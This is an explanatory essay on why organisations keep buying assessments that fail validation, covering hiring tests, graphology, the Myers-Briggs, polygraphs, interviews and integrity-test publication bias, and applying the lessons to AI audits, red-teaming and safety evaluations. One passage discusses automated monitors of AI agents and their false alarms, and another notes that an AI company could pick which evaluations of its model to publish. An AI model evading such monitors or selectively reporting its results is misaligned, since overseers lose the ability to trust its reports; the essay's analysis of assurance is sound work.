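# Why organizations keep buying assessments that fail validation, and what that means for AI assurance

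## What it means to validate an assessment

An assessment is any procedure sold to judge a person, a product or an organization. Employers buy assessments of job applicants, such as ability tests, personality questionnaires and, in some places, handwriting analysis. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) hire outside firms to examine and report on their models or safety practices. The assessor is the person or firm that does the examining, and the assessed party is whoever is examined. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, such as an employer, a customer, a regulator or the public.

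Validation means checking with data whether an assessment's results support the conclusions people draw from them. Psychologists who study hiring have done this for about a century, and organizations kept buying some of the tools they tested for decades after the results came back weak. AI assurance, the checking of claims about an AI system or its developer by audit, testing or certification, is much younger. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the British market was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and described the quality of its services as "currently unclear". The basic concepts are easier to learn from hiring, where researchers have had time to quantify them.

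### Criterion and validity coefficient

A mill hiring millwrights, the mechanics who service its machines, might give each candidate a test of mechanical skill and later record how well each one services the machines. That record is the criterion, the outcome an assessment should predict. The correlation between test scores and the criterion is the validity coefficient, written r. At 0 the scores have no relation to later work, and at 1 they predict it perfectly.

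The millwright case comes from a 1999 U.S. Department of Labor guide for employers, which also gives a rough scale for judging a single test. An r above .35 is "very beneficial", .21 to .35 is likely to be useful, .11 to .20 depends on circumstances, and anything below .11 is unlikely to help. Coefficients rarely exceed .40, because success in a job depends on many things that one test cannot measure.

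Counting good and bad hires gives a fairer picture of these correlations than squaring them does. The square of r is the share of the variation in job performance that goes along with test scores. For r = .30 that share is only 9%, which makes the test look close to worthless.

### What a coefficient of .30 is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 places, and 700 of them would do the job well. An employer who chose by lottery, or by a test with r = 0, would make about 210 good hires, or 70%. An employer who hired the 300 top scorers on a test with r = .30 would make about 245, or 82%.

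H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published the method behind this calculation in 1939. As the software guide *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* sets it out, the method needs three inputs: the base rate (the share of applicants who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share the employer hires) and r. It treats test score X and job performance Y as bivariate normal, meaning roughly that both follow a bell curve and that performance rises with the score along a straight line, with even scatter around it. The selection ratio fixes a cutoff x on the test, and the base rate fixes a cutoff y on performance, above which a worker counts as a success. Then:

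share of hires who succeed = P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x)

In the example, the test cutoff is 0.52 standard deviations above the average applicant and the performance cutoff is 0.52 below. The denominator is .30, the share of applicants above the test cutoff. With r = 0 the two events are independent, so the numerator is .30 × .70 = .21 and the answer is 70%. With r = .30 the numerator rises to about .245, which gives 82%. The results for other values of r, with the same applicants and number of places, are as follows.

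| r | Good hires out of 300 | Share of hires who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 70% |
| .10 | 222 | 74% |
| .30 | 245 | 82% |
| .50 | 267 | 89% |
| 1 | 300 | 100% |

So a test at .30 brings 35 extra good hires, about one for every eight or nine places. That is worth a significant amount of money to a large employer, but the improvement is modest, because seven in ten hires would succeed even with a worthless test. About 455 of the 700 applicants rejected using the .30 test would also have done well.

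The gain depends heavily on the other two inputs. If only half of the applicants would succeed and the employer takes the top fifth, a test with r = .35 raises the success rate from 50% to about 70%. All of these figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores can differ. The Department of Labor advises employers to look for a higher coefficient where a bad hire could be dangerous, and to accept a lower one where the work needs little skill and applicants are scarce.

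### Reliability is a different property

A test is reliable if it gives consistent scores. Consistency can mean that two raters agree, that the same person gets similar scores on two occasions, or that the items on the test correlate with one another. Test manuals often convert reliability into a margin of error called the standard error of measurement. If that error is 2 points and an applicant scores 91, the applicant's true score probably lies between 89 and 93.

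None of this shows that the score predicts anything. Two handwriting analysts who trained at the same school might agree about every sample they see, even if the slant of a letter has no bearing on selling insurance. A score cannot predict performance if it is mostly noise, but even a perfectly consistent score can be irrelevant to performance.

Correlating scores with a criterion is only one way to gather evidence of validity. A typing test's content clearly supports its use for a secretarial job that involves a lot of typing, because the test is a sample of the work, but not for a job that involves little typing. Abstract traits need a different approach. A bank that wants to test applicants for "numerical aptitude" cannot observe it directly, so the bank has to show both that the test measures the aptitude and that the aptitude is associated with success at the bank. Construct validity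 is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after.

A test can be too narrow to capture its construct, as when an anxiety test covers only bodily symptoms such as a racing heart. It can also measure something outside the construct. If the bank's arithmetic problems are written as long paragraphs, the scores partly reflect reading skill. Such a test might still predict performance if the bank's clerks read a lot, but the bank would be wrong about why it worked and could make mistakes when it used the test for a different job.

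For this reason psychologists avoid calling a test valid without saying for what. The *Testing Standards*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published with two other American associations since 1966, define validity in terms of how scores are interpreted for a particular use. A test that predicts how managers solve problems may not do so for clerks. The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), cover hiring specifically, and the American Psychological Association approved them as its official statement. A lack of methods for checking tests therefore does not explain why employers bought weak ones.

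### Current staff or applicants

An employer can collect criterion data in two ways. In a predictive design, it tests applicants and, months or years later, compares the scores of those it hired with their job performance. In a concurrent design, it tests current staff and compares their scores with their present performance. The concurrent design is quicker and much more common. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate that it accounts for about 80% of the studies in the large research summaries on hiring methods. Its weakness is that current staff have learned on the job and have less reason than applicants to polish their answers.

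Both designs can suffer from range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another on the test than the applicants did. Return to the 1,000 applicants and the test with r = .30. The employer can only measure the job performance of the 300 it hired, and all 300 scored near the top. Their scores spread about half as widely as those of the whole pool. With so little difference left between high and low scorers, the correlation shrinks. The standard formula is:

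r among those hired = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If an employer hires the top 30%, u is about .51, and a correlation of .30 among all applicants falls to about .16 among those hired. On the Department of Labor's scale, the same test drops from "likely to be useful" to "depends on circumstances."

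Researchers therefore run the formula backwards to estimate what r would have been among all applicants. They also correct for errors in measuring performance, which lower the correlation too. Both corrections are legitimate in principle, but the correction for range restriction is easy to overdo. If an employer hires strictly on the test and takes the top half, the spread of scores falls to .60 of its original size, which calls for a large correction. In a concurrent study, though, the employer hired its staff by some other method, perhaps an interview. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, calculated that the spread then stays at .90 or more, so little correction is needed, as long as the other method correlates at .50 or less with the test and the employer hired more than a tenth of applicants.

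Earlier summaries had applied the large correction from predictive studies to concurrent ones too, and undoing this lowered the accepted coefficients of many hiring methods by .10 to .20. Other psychologists have objected that leaving the correction out of concurrent studies goes too far. The seller of the test above could quote .16 or .30 from the same 300 hires, and each figure would be right for a different group of people. A buyer who does not know to ask which group a figure describes has little chance of comparing two products.

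### The forms of AI assurance

The vocabulary of AI assurance is less settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies. It distinguishes two kinds of assessment, verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it).

An audit examines a system or organization against stated criteria and ends in a reported judgement. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets, and the resulting claim is that the system performs as intended. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to draw harmful output from GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to its technical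 report on the model. Red-teaming can show that a fault exists, but it gives weaker evidence that there are no others. A safety evaluation measures what a system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, run such tests on new models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. The resulting claims concern a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards at the time of the test. Certification is an assessor's formal statement that a standard has been met. In January 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Such a certificate attests that the company has the required procedures in place, but it offers no direct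 evidence about how any one model behaves. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the assessor itself, and in Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service.

Auditors and psychologists mean different things by "criterion," which causes confusion when the two fields meet. An auditor's criteria are requirements, such as keeping a log of incidents, while a psychologist's criterion is an outcome, such as job performance. A company can meet every requirement on an auditor's list and still release a product that hurts people, just as an applicant can pass every test and fail at the job. An audit can correctly report that a company keeps a log, but finding out whether companies with logs cause less harm requires outcome data.

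For a safety evaluation, the natural criterion would be harm after release. A predictive study would score many systems, release them all and record what happened. Nobody is going to run that study in full, for good reasons. Developers repair the faults that a test finds and may hold back a system that does badly, so the released systems are mostly ones that passed. This range restriction would make even a good test look weak in the data. Systems also change after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also ask auditors to protect the construct validity of their evaluations, using the psychologists' term, but AI assurance does not yet have an equivalent of the hiring researchers' tables of coefficients.

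There are three possible explanations for why employers kept buying selection tools that failed validation. Sellers profit from favourable evidence, so that is the evidence customers see. Buyers cannot judge a tool's accuracy even after using it, which makes it what economists call a credence good. And buying a tool can bring legitimacy by showing a board, a court or the public that the organization took care, whether or not the tool works. Brundage and colleagues evidently think the same forces could act on AI assurance, since they list the danger that auditing becomes a "checkbox exercise" among the problems to solve. But there are also reasons to expect a difference. A red team that breaks a system can provide the exact steps for a sceptic to repeat, whereas handwriting analysts could offer no such demonstration. Some of the most prominent testers are also government institutes with nothing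 to sell. Each explanation therefore has to be considered separately, and the comparison may hold for certificates but fail for red-teaming.

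## Selection tools that stayed in use despite weak evidence

Psychologists have criticized graphology, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, the polygraph and the unstructured interview for decades, but for different reasons, so an explanation of why one stayed in use may not fit the others. Graphologists' judgements contain almost no information about job performance beyond what the text of a letter reveals. The Myers-Briggs measures something real, but its publisher tells employers not to use it for hiring. The polygraph detects lies better than chance, but it works badly when very few of the people tested are guilty. The unstructured interview predicts performance a little, but employers could fairly easily do better.

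### Graphology

Graphologists claim to read character from handwriting. For example, mostly rightward strokes supposedly indicate a goal-directed person (Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham, *The Psychology of Personnel Selection*). *The predictive validity of graphological inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) provides the main evidence on whether this helps employers. It pooled 17 studies in which 63 graphologists and 51 other people judged 1,223 handwriting samples, and compared the judgements with measures of the writers' job performance.

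The control group consisted of 51 psychologists and laypeople. An applicant's handwritten letter is usually about the applicant, so anyone who reads it learns something about the writer's education, experience and command of the language. A graphologist could therefore make decent predictions without learning anything from the handwriting.

The graphologists seem to have drawn on the content of the samples rather than the handwriting. When the content was informative, their judgements correlated with overall performance at between .15 and .18. The correlations for all groups of judges ranged from .14 to .21, and psychologists who knew no graphology did better than the graphologists on every dimension. In the few cases where the text was neutral, the graphologists' validity was near zero.

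*Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?* (Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues, 1986) reports an earlier experiment in which graphologists rated bank employees on several job-relevant traits, based on their handwritten autobiographies. A clinical psychologist rated the same texts. Both the graphologists' and the psychologist's ratings typically correlated between .2 and .3 with evaluations by the employees' supervisors. The researchers then extracted plain facts from the texts, such as the writer's education, and combined them in a simple linear formula, which predicted the evaluations better than any of the human judges did. In a second study, graphologists tried to identify which of eight professions each of 40 successful people belonged to, using uniform texts, and did not do significantly better than chance.

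An employer who validated its graphologist in the ordinary way could easily miss this. Suppose it had 1,000 applicants, 700 of them capable, for 300 places, as in the earlier example. A graphologist with a validity of .16 would produce about 229 good hires, against 210 from a lottery. The employer would have accurate data showing that graphology worked. But it would have done at least as well by asking a psychologist to read the letters, or by writing down each applicant's education. A validity coefficient only counts in favour of an assessment if it is higher than the buyer could get from the same material without the assessment.

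The evidence on personality is similar. Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham describe Geoffrey Dean's 1992 review of more than 200 studies, which found an effect of .12 for inferring personality from neutral texts. Dean thought flawed studies might have inflated even this figure. Some of the remaining effect could come from the writer's sex or social class, which people can partly guess from handwriting but an employer can find out more simply. Graphologists also disagree a lot about what handwriting means. Their interpretations correlated at .42 on average, compared with .30 for untrained people.

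### The Myers-Briggs indicator

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based their questionnaire on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types and produced the first version in 1943. The questionnaire asks about four pairs of preferences, such as extraversion versus introversion and thinking versus feeling, and sorts people into 16 types, each with a four-letter code.

The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, answers "No" when asked whether employers can use the test for selection, and gives several reasons. Applicants can easily fake an ideal profile because the questions don't hide what they measure, and the test has no scale for catching people who do. It also asks what people prefer rather than what they are good at, and someone who prefers introversion may be an excellent public speaker. People are also supposed to settle on their own type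 in a feedback session, which would let an applicant pick whichever type the employer wanted.

The company adds that no meaningful studies have evaluated how well the test predicts job performance, and it considers this appropriate. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *MBTI Code of Ethics* calls it unethical to screen applicants with the results. According to the training association ATD, people who use the questionnaire must agree not to use it for selection. So employers who hire with the Myers-Briggs are using a test that has not been meaningfully studied for that purpose, which is not quite the same as using one that failed validation.

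The Myers-Briggs partly measures the same traits as the "Big Five" tests that academic psychologists favour. The company cites a pooled analysis of seven samples, totalling 2,243 people who took both kinds of test. The extraversion scales correlated at .79, and the Myers-Briggs judging–perceiving scale correlated at .53 with conscientiousness. Conscientiousness weakly predicts job performance, with a correlation that psychologists currently estimate at about .19. If the judging–perceiving scale predicted performance only through this overlap, its correlation with performance would be around .10 (.53 × .19), before accounting for applicants who fake their answers. This figure is a guess based on averages from other research, but it is just under the threshold below which the Department of Labor's guide considers a test unlikely to help.

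Critics often bring up the test's reliability instead. A widely quoted figure is that half of all people get a different type when they retake the test after five weeks. In a 2018 white paper for The Myers-Briggs Company, the consultant Patrick Kerwin traced this figure to a 1979 study of a version that the company had long since retired. On the version released in 1998, he noted, 65% of people kept all four letters after four weeks. His objection was fair, but the company now reports that only just over half of people keep their type on the newest version, in a sample that retook it up to 15 weeks later. That is close to the old figure, though the comparison isn't exact because the gap between sittings is longer.

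The individual scales are much steadier than this suggests, with scores on each correlating at .81 to .86 between sittings. The types are less stable because each scale is cut in two, so a person near the cutoff can switch letters after changing one or two answers. If each letter stays the same 84% of the time, and the four letters change independently, the whole type stays the same about 50% of the time (.84⁴). The company correctly notes that random sorting would give a match only 6.25% of the time, but that is a very low standard. More usefully, it also notes that when a single letter changes, it is usually the one that was least clear to begin with.

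*In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Research Council review of ways to improve performance for the US Army and similar organizations, concluded that there was too little well-designed research to justify using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator in career counselling. The publisher endorses that use, so this conclusion went further than the publisher's warning about hiring. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, however, offers the test to people considering a career change, and its *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* page describes the test as reliable and valid.

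### The polygraph and rare offenders

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions, and an examiner looks for reactions that suggest lying. US law has barred most private employers from using it since 1988, but federal security agencies still screen staff with it. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, asked the National Research Council whether this screening made sense, and the council answered in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

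The council's committee found that the polygraph did better than guessing. On a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its median accuracy was .86 in laboratory experiments and .89 in field studies. These studies mostly concerned specific incidents, such as a theft, where the examiner knows what to ask about. Screening involves vaguer questions about things that may never have happened, and the committee thought accuracy there was almost certainly lower.

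It then worked through an example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a test with an accuracy of .90. The examiners have to choose how suspicious a reaction must be to count as a failure. They can set the threshold to catch most of the spies or to limit how many innocent employees fail.

| Threshold | Result | Spies | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
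| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to protect the innocent | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the suspicious setting, about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy, so the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the lenient setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass.

The problem lies mainly in how rare spies are. If s is the share of guilty people who fail the test, f is the share of innocent people who fail it and b is the share of all those tested who are guilty, then:

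share of failures who are guilty = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

At the suspicious setting, the test flags 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent ones. Suppose the police use it at that setting on 100 suspects, 50 of whom are guilty. It flags 40 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, so 83% of those who fail are guilty. Among the 10,000 employees, of whom 1 in 1,000 is guilty, 0.5% of those who fail are guilty. A police examiner could reasonably come to trust the test and then be badly wrong about how well it would work in a weapons laboratory.

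This also matters for AI, because some of the behaviour developers most want to detect is rare. An automated monitor that flags suspicious actions by AI agents could be very accurate in a test where half the actions were harmful, yet produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Those false alarms may do much less harm, though. Checking a flagged piece of code might take a few minutes, whereas an employee wrongly suspected of spying can lose their career.

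### The unstructured interview

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. For more than twenty years, the standard source for comparing the two was *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. Sackett and colleagues revised such estimates in 2022. Both sets of figures estimate the correlation between a method's results and job performance.

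| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .19 |

On the older figures, an unstructured interview was a good tool, though worse than some others. Its validity of .38 would have put it in the top band of the Department of Labor's rough scale. The revised figure is half that, .19, about the same as for a short questionnaire on conscientiousness. With the same 1,000 applicants and 300 places, unstructured interviews would yield about 232 good hires, compared with 210 from a lottery and 258 from structured interviews. An employer who uses unstructured interviews instead of structured ones therefore gives up about 26 good hires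 out of 300.

Structured interviews do take work to set up. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that managers have no ready-made standard version to use. Someone has to write questions suited to the job and train people to score the answers, and asking random questions in a fixed order probably wouldn't help. A small firm that hires two people a year might reasonably decide not to bother, but a large firm has much less excuse.

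Employers run unstructured interviews with their own staff, and hardly anyone makes money by selling them, so the marketing of favourable evidence can't be the main reason they persist. Sellers' marketing also doesn't easily explain the use of the Myers-Briggs in hiring, because its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, warns employers against it. But the company does sell an alternative, and its press release *Should Personality Assessments Be Used in Hiring?* (2021) recommends that product, the California Psychological Inventory, for selection.

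### The dispute over the revised figures

A personnel manager who looked up the validity of cognitive ability tests would have found .51 in 2021 and .31 a year later. The tests hadn't changed, and most of the drop came about because Sackett and colleagues stopped correcting for range restriction in studies of current staff.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that one rule cannot suit every kind of test. They put u, the spread of scores among staff relative to applicants, at around .90 for personality tests, as Sackett and colleagues do, but cite averages of around .70 for cognitive ability. Kulikowski suggests that this is because even employers that never give a cognitive test select on ability indirectly, by asking for degrees and holding interviews. People also tend to move into jobs that match their ability. The staff of any one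 occupation would then be more alike in ability than the people who apply to it.

The choice of u matters a great deal. If the standard formula is run backwards from .31, a u of .90 gives a validity of about .34 for cognitive tests, while a u of .70 gives .42. The latter equals the revised figure for structured interviews, so the headline finding that structured interviews now come first depends on a number that the original studies mostly didn't record. (The formula assumes that employers selected directly on the test. The critics would use a more elaborate one for indirect selection, but the direction is the same.)

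Sackett and colleagues' case also depends on studies of current staff having less range restriction than studies that follow applicants. Oh and colleagues reply that the two designs have tended to produce similar validity coefficients. They rely partly on *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984), which found roughly equal validities in each. This is suggestive, but other differences between the designs, such as current staff having less reason to fake their answers, could cancel out a difference in range restriction.

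Both sides agree that the spread of applicants' scores cannot be calculated from a study of current staff, because no applicants were tested. Oh and colleagues would estimate it from national norms, reduced by about 10% because people who apply for a particular job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. The 10% comes from a 1994 study that Sackett co-wrote, but he and his colleagues have since become sceptical of estimates that pool data across jobs. For cognitive tests, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, since leaving out the correction amounts to assuming that u is 1, and hardly anyone believes that. It is unclear how far the .31 should rise.

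Kulikowski also objects that the two headline figures for cognitive ability cover different sets of jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 mixes jobs of all kinds, and cognitive tests predict better in complex work. The revised estimate for cognitive ability also rests on more evidence (884 samples and 88,894 people) than the one for structured interviews (105 samples and 7,864 people).

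None of this is evidence for the weak tools. Corrections for range restriction scale a correlation up, so they barely change one that is near zero, and Schmidt and Hunter, who corrected generously, still put graphology at .02. The revision's critics defend cognitive tests but say little in favor of the unstructured interview, which is less valid than the structured one in both sets of figures. The validity of the good tools is now less certain, which makes it harder to say how much an employer loses by ignoring them. The gap in validity between a cognitive test and an unstructured interview is .13 in the older figures and .12 in the newer ones, but the newer figures put the cognitive test's own validity much lower.

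### How common the weak tools are

It helps to know how many employers use a bad tool before explaining why they keep buying it, but the usual figure for graphology, 85% of European companies, has no data behind it. *How Widespread is Graphology in Personnel Selection Practice?* (Bangerter, König and colleagues, 2009) traced the figure to a 1979 article in *Dun's Review*, an American business magazine, which gave it as an estimate without data. The figure then spread into the scientific literature, including papers by Neter and Ben-Shakhar and by Schmidt and Hunter, even though these researchers were careful about whether graphology works.

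Later sources also overstated better-sourced figures. A 1996 survey found that 68% of responding members of a Swiss personnel managers' society had used graphology, which a newspaper reported in 2004 as 70% of Swiss companies. Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham report that between 38% and 93% of organizations in Europe use graphology, but Bangerter and colleagues cite the same two surveys, from 1994 and 1991, as estimates for France alone.

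To measure the use of graphology without relying on what people reported, Bangerter and colleagues searched about 30,000 job advertisements, covering 45,000 vacancies, from newspapers published in German-speaking Switzerland between 1950 and 2007. Graphologists need handwriting, so the researchers looked for 19 German words and phrases that ask for a handwritten letter. On average, 2.7% of vacancies asked for one. The share fell over time and was below 1% from 2000 onwards. They also checked 10,462 French-language advertisements from 2006, where one might expect more graphology, and found that 2.4% asked for a handwritten letter.

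In a second study, the researchers telephoned 63 recruiters whose advertisements in a French-language Swiss newspaper had asked for handwritten letters. Only 14 of them (22%) analysed the handwriting. The others mostly wanted to form a first impression, screen out sloppy applications, or deter people who weren't serious. If 2.4% of advertisements ask for a letter and 22% of those employers analyse it, graphology affects about one vacancy in 190.

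That figure is probably too low, since an employer can ask for a handwriting sample later in the process. A non-representative 2007 survey of Swiss recruiters found that 16% had used graphology in the previous 18 months. Both results can be true, because a recruiter who used it once for a senior post would count as a user in the survey but fill most vacancies without it. The true figure for Switzerland is still far below 85%. France may be an exception. In surveys from Italy, Greece and the Netherlands, fewer than 10% of applicants had come across graphology.

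The other three studies looked at what people believed. Among 92 students, 54% thought employers used handwritten letters to interpret applicants' handwriting, and so did 72% of 67 recruiters who did not ask for such letters themselves. Both groups were about right on the other uses of the letters, so they weren't just ignorant of hiring. In an experiment, 131 students read a job advertisement and rated how likely the company was to use graphology, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.5 when the advertisement asked for a handwritten letter, 2.2 when it asked for an ordinary letter, and 2.4 when it mentioned no letter. The researchers also examined 35 advice books on writing application letters, most of them published in France. Thirty-two mentioned graphology and only four mentioned any criticism of it.

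Bangerter and colleagues suspect that the myth helps graphology survive, because people tend to approve of methods they think are common. Other surveys have found that correlation, but the five studies tested only whether the myth exists, not whether believing it makes a recruiter more likely to hire a graphologist. Use of graphology also shrank for decades even though nearly everyone assumed the opposite.

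Usage figures for the Myers-Briggs have become distorted as they were repeated. The publisher's 2018 white paper says that 88 of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, had been clients in the previous five years. Live Science's *How Accurate Is the Myers-Briggs Personality Test?* cites the company but puts the figure at more than 88% of the Fortune 500, using the test "in hiring and training". The Myers-Briggs Company's *History Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Assessment* reports up to 1.5 million assessments a year, taken by people who include employees of most Fortune 500 firms. A firm would count as a user on this basis if a single employee took the assessment on a training course.

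Industry-wide figures are no more reliable. Quartz's *The problem with all those personality tests* reports that sales of workplace personality tests total $2 billion a year and that about 80% of Fortune 500 companies use them, but it gives no source for either number. The 80% figure covers tests for both hiring and existing staff, and it includes well-supported questionnaires as well as the Myers-Briggs.

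Some employers have hired by personality type. EBSCO's reference entry *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* mentions a backlash against the practice in South Korea, where the test has become very popular, and Kerwin's white paper for the test's publisher warns that companies that do it risk being sued. But the published totals don't distinguish these employers from companies that buy the test for a team-building day, which is roughly what the publisher recommends.

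## How sellers come to report better evidence than independent researchers find

An employer who wants to know whether a test predicts job performance will often ask the company that sells it. The company may send a brochure or, to a more careful buyer, a technical manual that lists validity coefficients from past studies. Even if every figure in the manual is accurate, the overall picture can be wrong, because the seller helped decide which outcomes to measure and which results to print.

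Psychologists have argued about this in most detail over integrity tests, questionnaires that employers use to identify applicants likely to steal or misbehave at work. Some include direct questions about honesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others use personality questions that conceal the test's purpose, such as whether the applicant makes the bed. Interest in these tests grew after the 1988 polygraph ban. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, includes an estimate that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used them, mainly to hire shop staff and other less-skilled workers.

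### Who runs the studies

The agency found that people who worked for the publishers had done most of the research on integrity tests, and that independent researchers had not replicated it. Publishers also closely guarded their scoring keys, the templates that turn answers into scores. Outsiders who wanted to study a test therefore needed the publisher's cooperation, which some publishers were reluctant to give.

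Publishers showed the agency many unpublished studies but asked it not to cite them, and a consultant's review of the tests' validity was not made public because it contained proprietary data. The agency concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly dismissed the claim that the tests predict dishonest behaviour. In *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) replied that the agency's report was scientifically flawed and could mislead businesses. Jones worked for London House and Harris for the Stanton Corporation, both integrity-testing companies.

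A publisher can do a good study of its own test. It knows the test best and has customers who can supply data, and hardly anyone else has a reason to pay for the work. But researchers seem to get better results for methods they favour, which psychologists call an allegiance effect. Lilienfeld and Jones, commenting on a 2008 study that suggested such an effect for tools that estimate a person's risk of offending, thought the cause was unknown and discussed possible explanations. Researchers may leave disappointing studies unpublished, report only some of the outcomes they measured, or rework an analysis until it looks better. They can do all of this without inventing data, and someone who believes in a test may sincerely think that a disappointing result came from a badly done study.

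### Which outcome they choose

Even with honest reporting, a publisher can get very different coefficients for the same test by changing the criterion. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, pooled 104 studies of these tests. For predicting misconduct at work, the average validity was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, .15 when the information came from company records, and .11 when it came from other people. (These figures include a correction for errors in measuring the outcome.)

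Self-reports have an advantage because most thieves don't get caught, but the same person answers the test and supplies the outcome. If a cashier admits to relaxed views about theft and then admits to stealing, that counts as a correct prediction. It also counts as correct if a cashier steals but lies on both forms, because the high honesty score matches the clean record the cashier reported. Part of the .42 may therefore reflect how candid people are.

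The tests look much worse when judged against theft that employers detect. In the studies that the Office of Technology Assessment examined, employers hired everyone who took the test and later caught between 2% and 10% of them stealing. Of those who had failed the test, 73% to 97% were not caught stealing. Publishers reasonably replied that some of these people had probably stolen without being caught, and they moved towards broader outcomes such as absence, lateness and dismissal. Employers do care about these outcomes, but adding them also gave publishers more results to choose from, and a brochure that quotes a single "validity" figure may not make clear which outcome it refers to.

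### What happens when only significant results reach the manual

Researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. In a study of 80 people, the correlation has to reach about .22. A seller who publishes only the significant positive results will overstate the test's validity by an amount that can be calculated.

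Take a test whose true r is .10, and imagine many studies of it with 80 people each. Their results will scatter around .10 by luck. The scatter is easiest to handle after converting each correlation with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The converted values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), or .114 for 80 people. The cutoff of .22 is 1.08 standard deviations above the true value, so only about 14% of the studies reach it. The average result among those studies is between .27 and .28. The same calculation for other true values gives the following results.

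| True r | Studies reaching positive significance | Average r in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | .26 |
| .10 | 14% | .27 |
| .20 | 43% | .30 |
| .30 | 78% | .34 |

The averages in the last column hardly differ, although the tests range from worthless to good. A buyer who sees seven significant studies with an average of .27 can't tell whether the seller ran 50 studies of a weak test or 280 studies of a useless one. The buyer would need to know how many studies the seller left out, and the manual doesn't include that number.

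The employer with 1,000 applicants and 300 places would expect a test with a reported validity of .27 or .28 to produce about 32 more good hires than choosing at random. If the true validity is .10, the test produces only about 12 more.

A seller can also select favorable results within a single study. Comparing a questionnaire's five scales with four outcomes each gives 20 correlations. If the test is worthless and the correlations are independent, the chance that at least one is positive and significant is about 40% (1 − .975²⁰). The same arithmetic applies to anyone who picks from many results, including an AI company that decides which evaluations of its model to publish.

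### Four vendors' manuals

In *Publication Bias: A Case Study of Four Test Vendors* (2006), Michael McDaniel, Hannah Rothstein and Deborah Whetzel looked for this kind of selection. They used a method called trim and fill to analyse the validity data in four companies' technical manuals.

The method starts from a plot of each study's correlation against its size. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, so the plot should look like a symmetrical funnel. If the seller has held back disappointing small studies, one side of the funnel will be thin. To estimate how many studies are missing, a common version ranks the studies by their distance from the average, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of those above it. It then calculates:

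missing studies = [4T − n(n + 1)] / (2n − 1)

T is the sum of those ranks and n is the number of studies. With ten studies in a balanced plot, T would be about 27.5 and the answer would be zero. If T were 45, the answer would be about four. The analyst removes that many of the highest results (the "trim"), recalculates the average, and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing. The analyst then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the low side (the "fill"), and averages the whole set.

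Two of the four vendors' manuals showed moderate to severe bias, and both of those vendors had tended to report only statistically significant correlations. The other two showed little or no bias. A blogger who writes for people who work in hiring was shocked that only two manuals were biased (*New issue of Personnel Psychology*, 2006).

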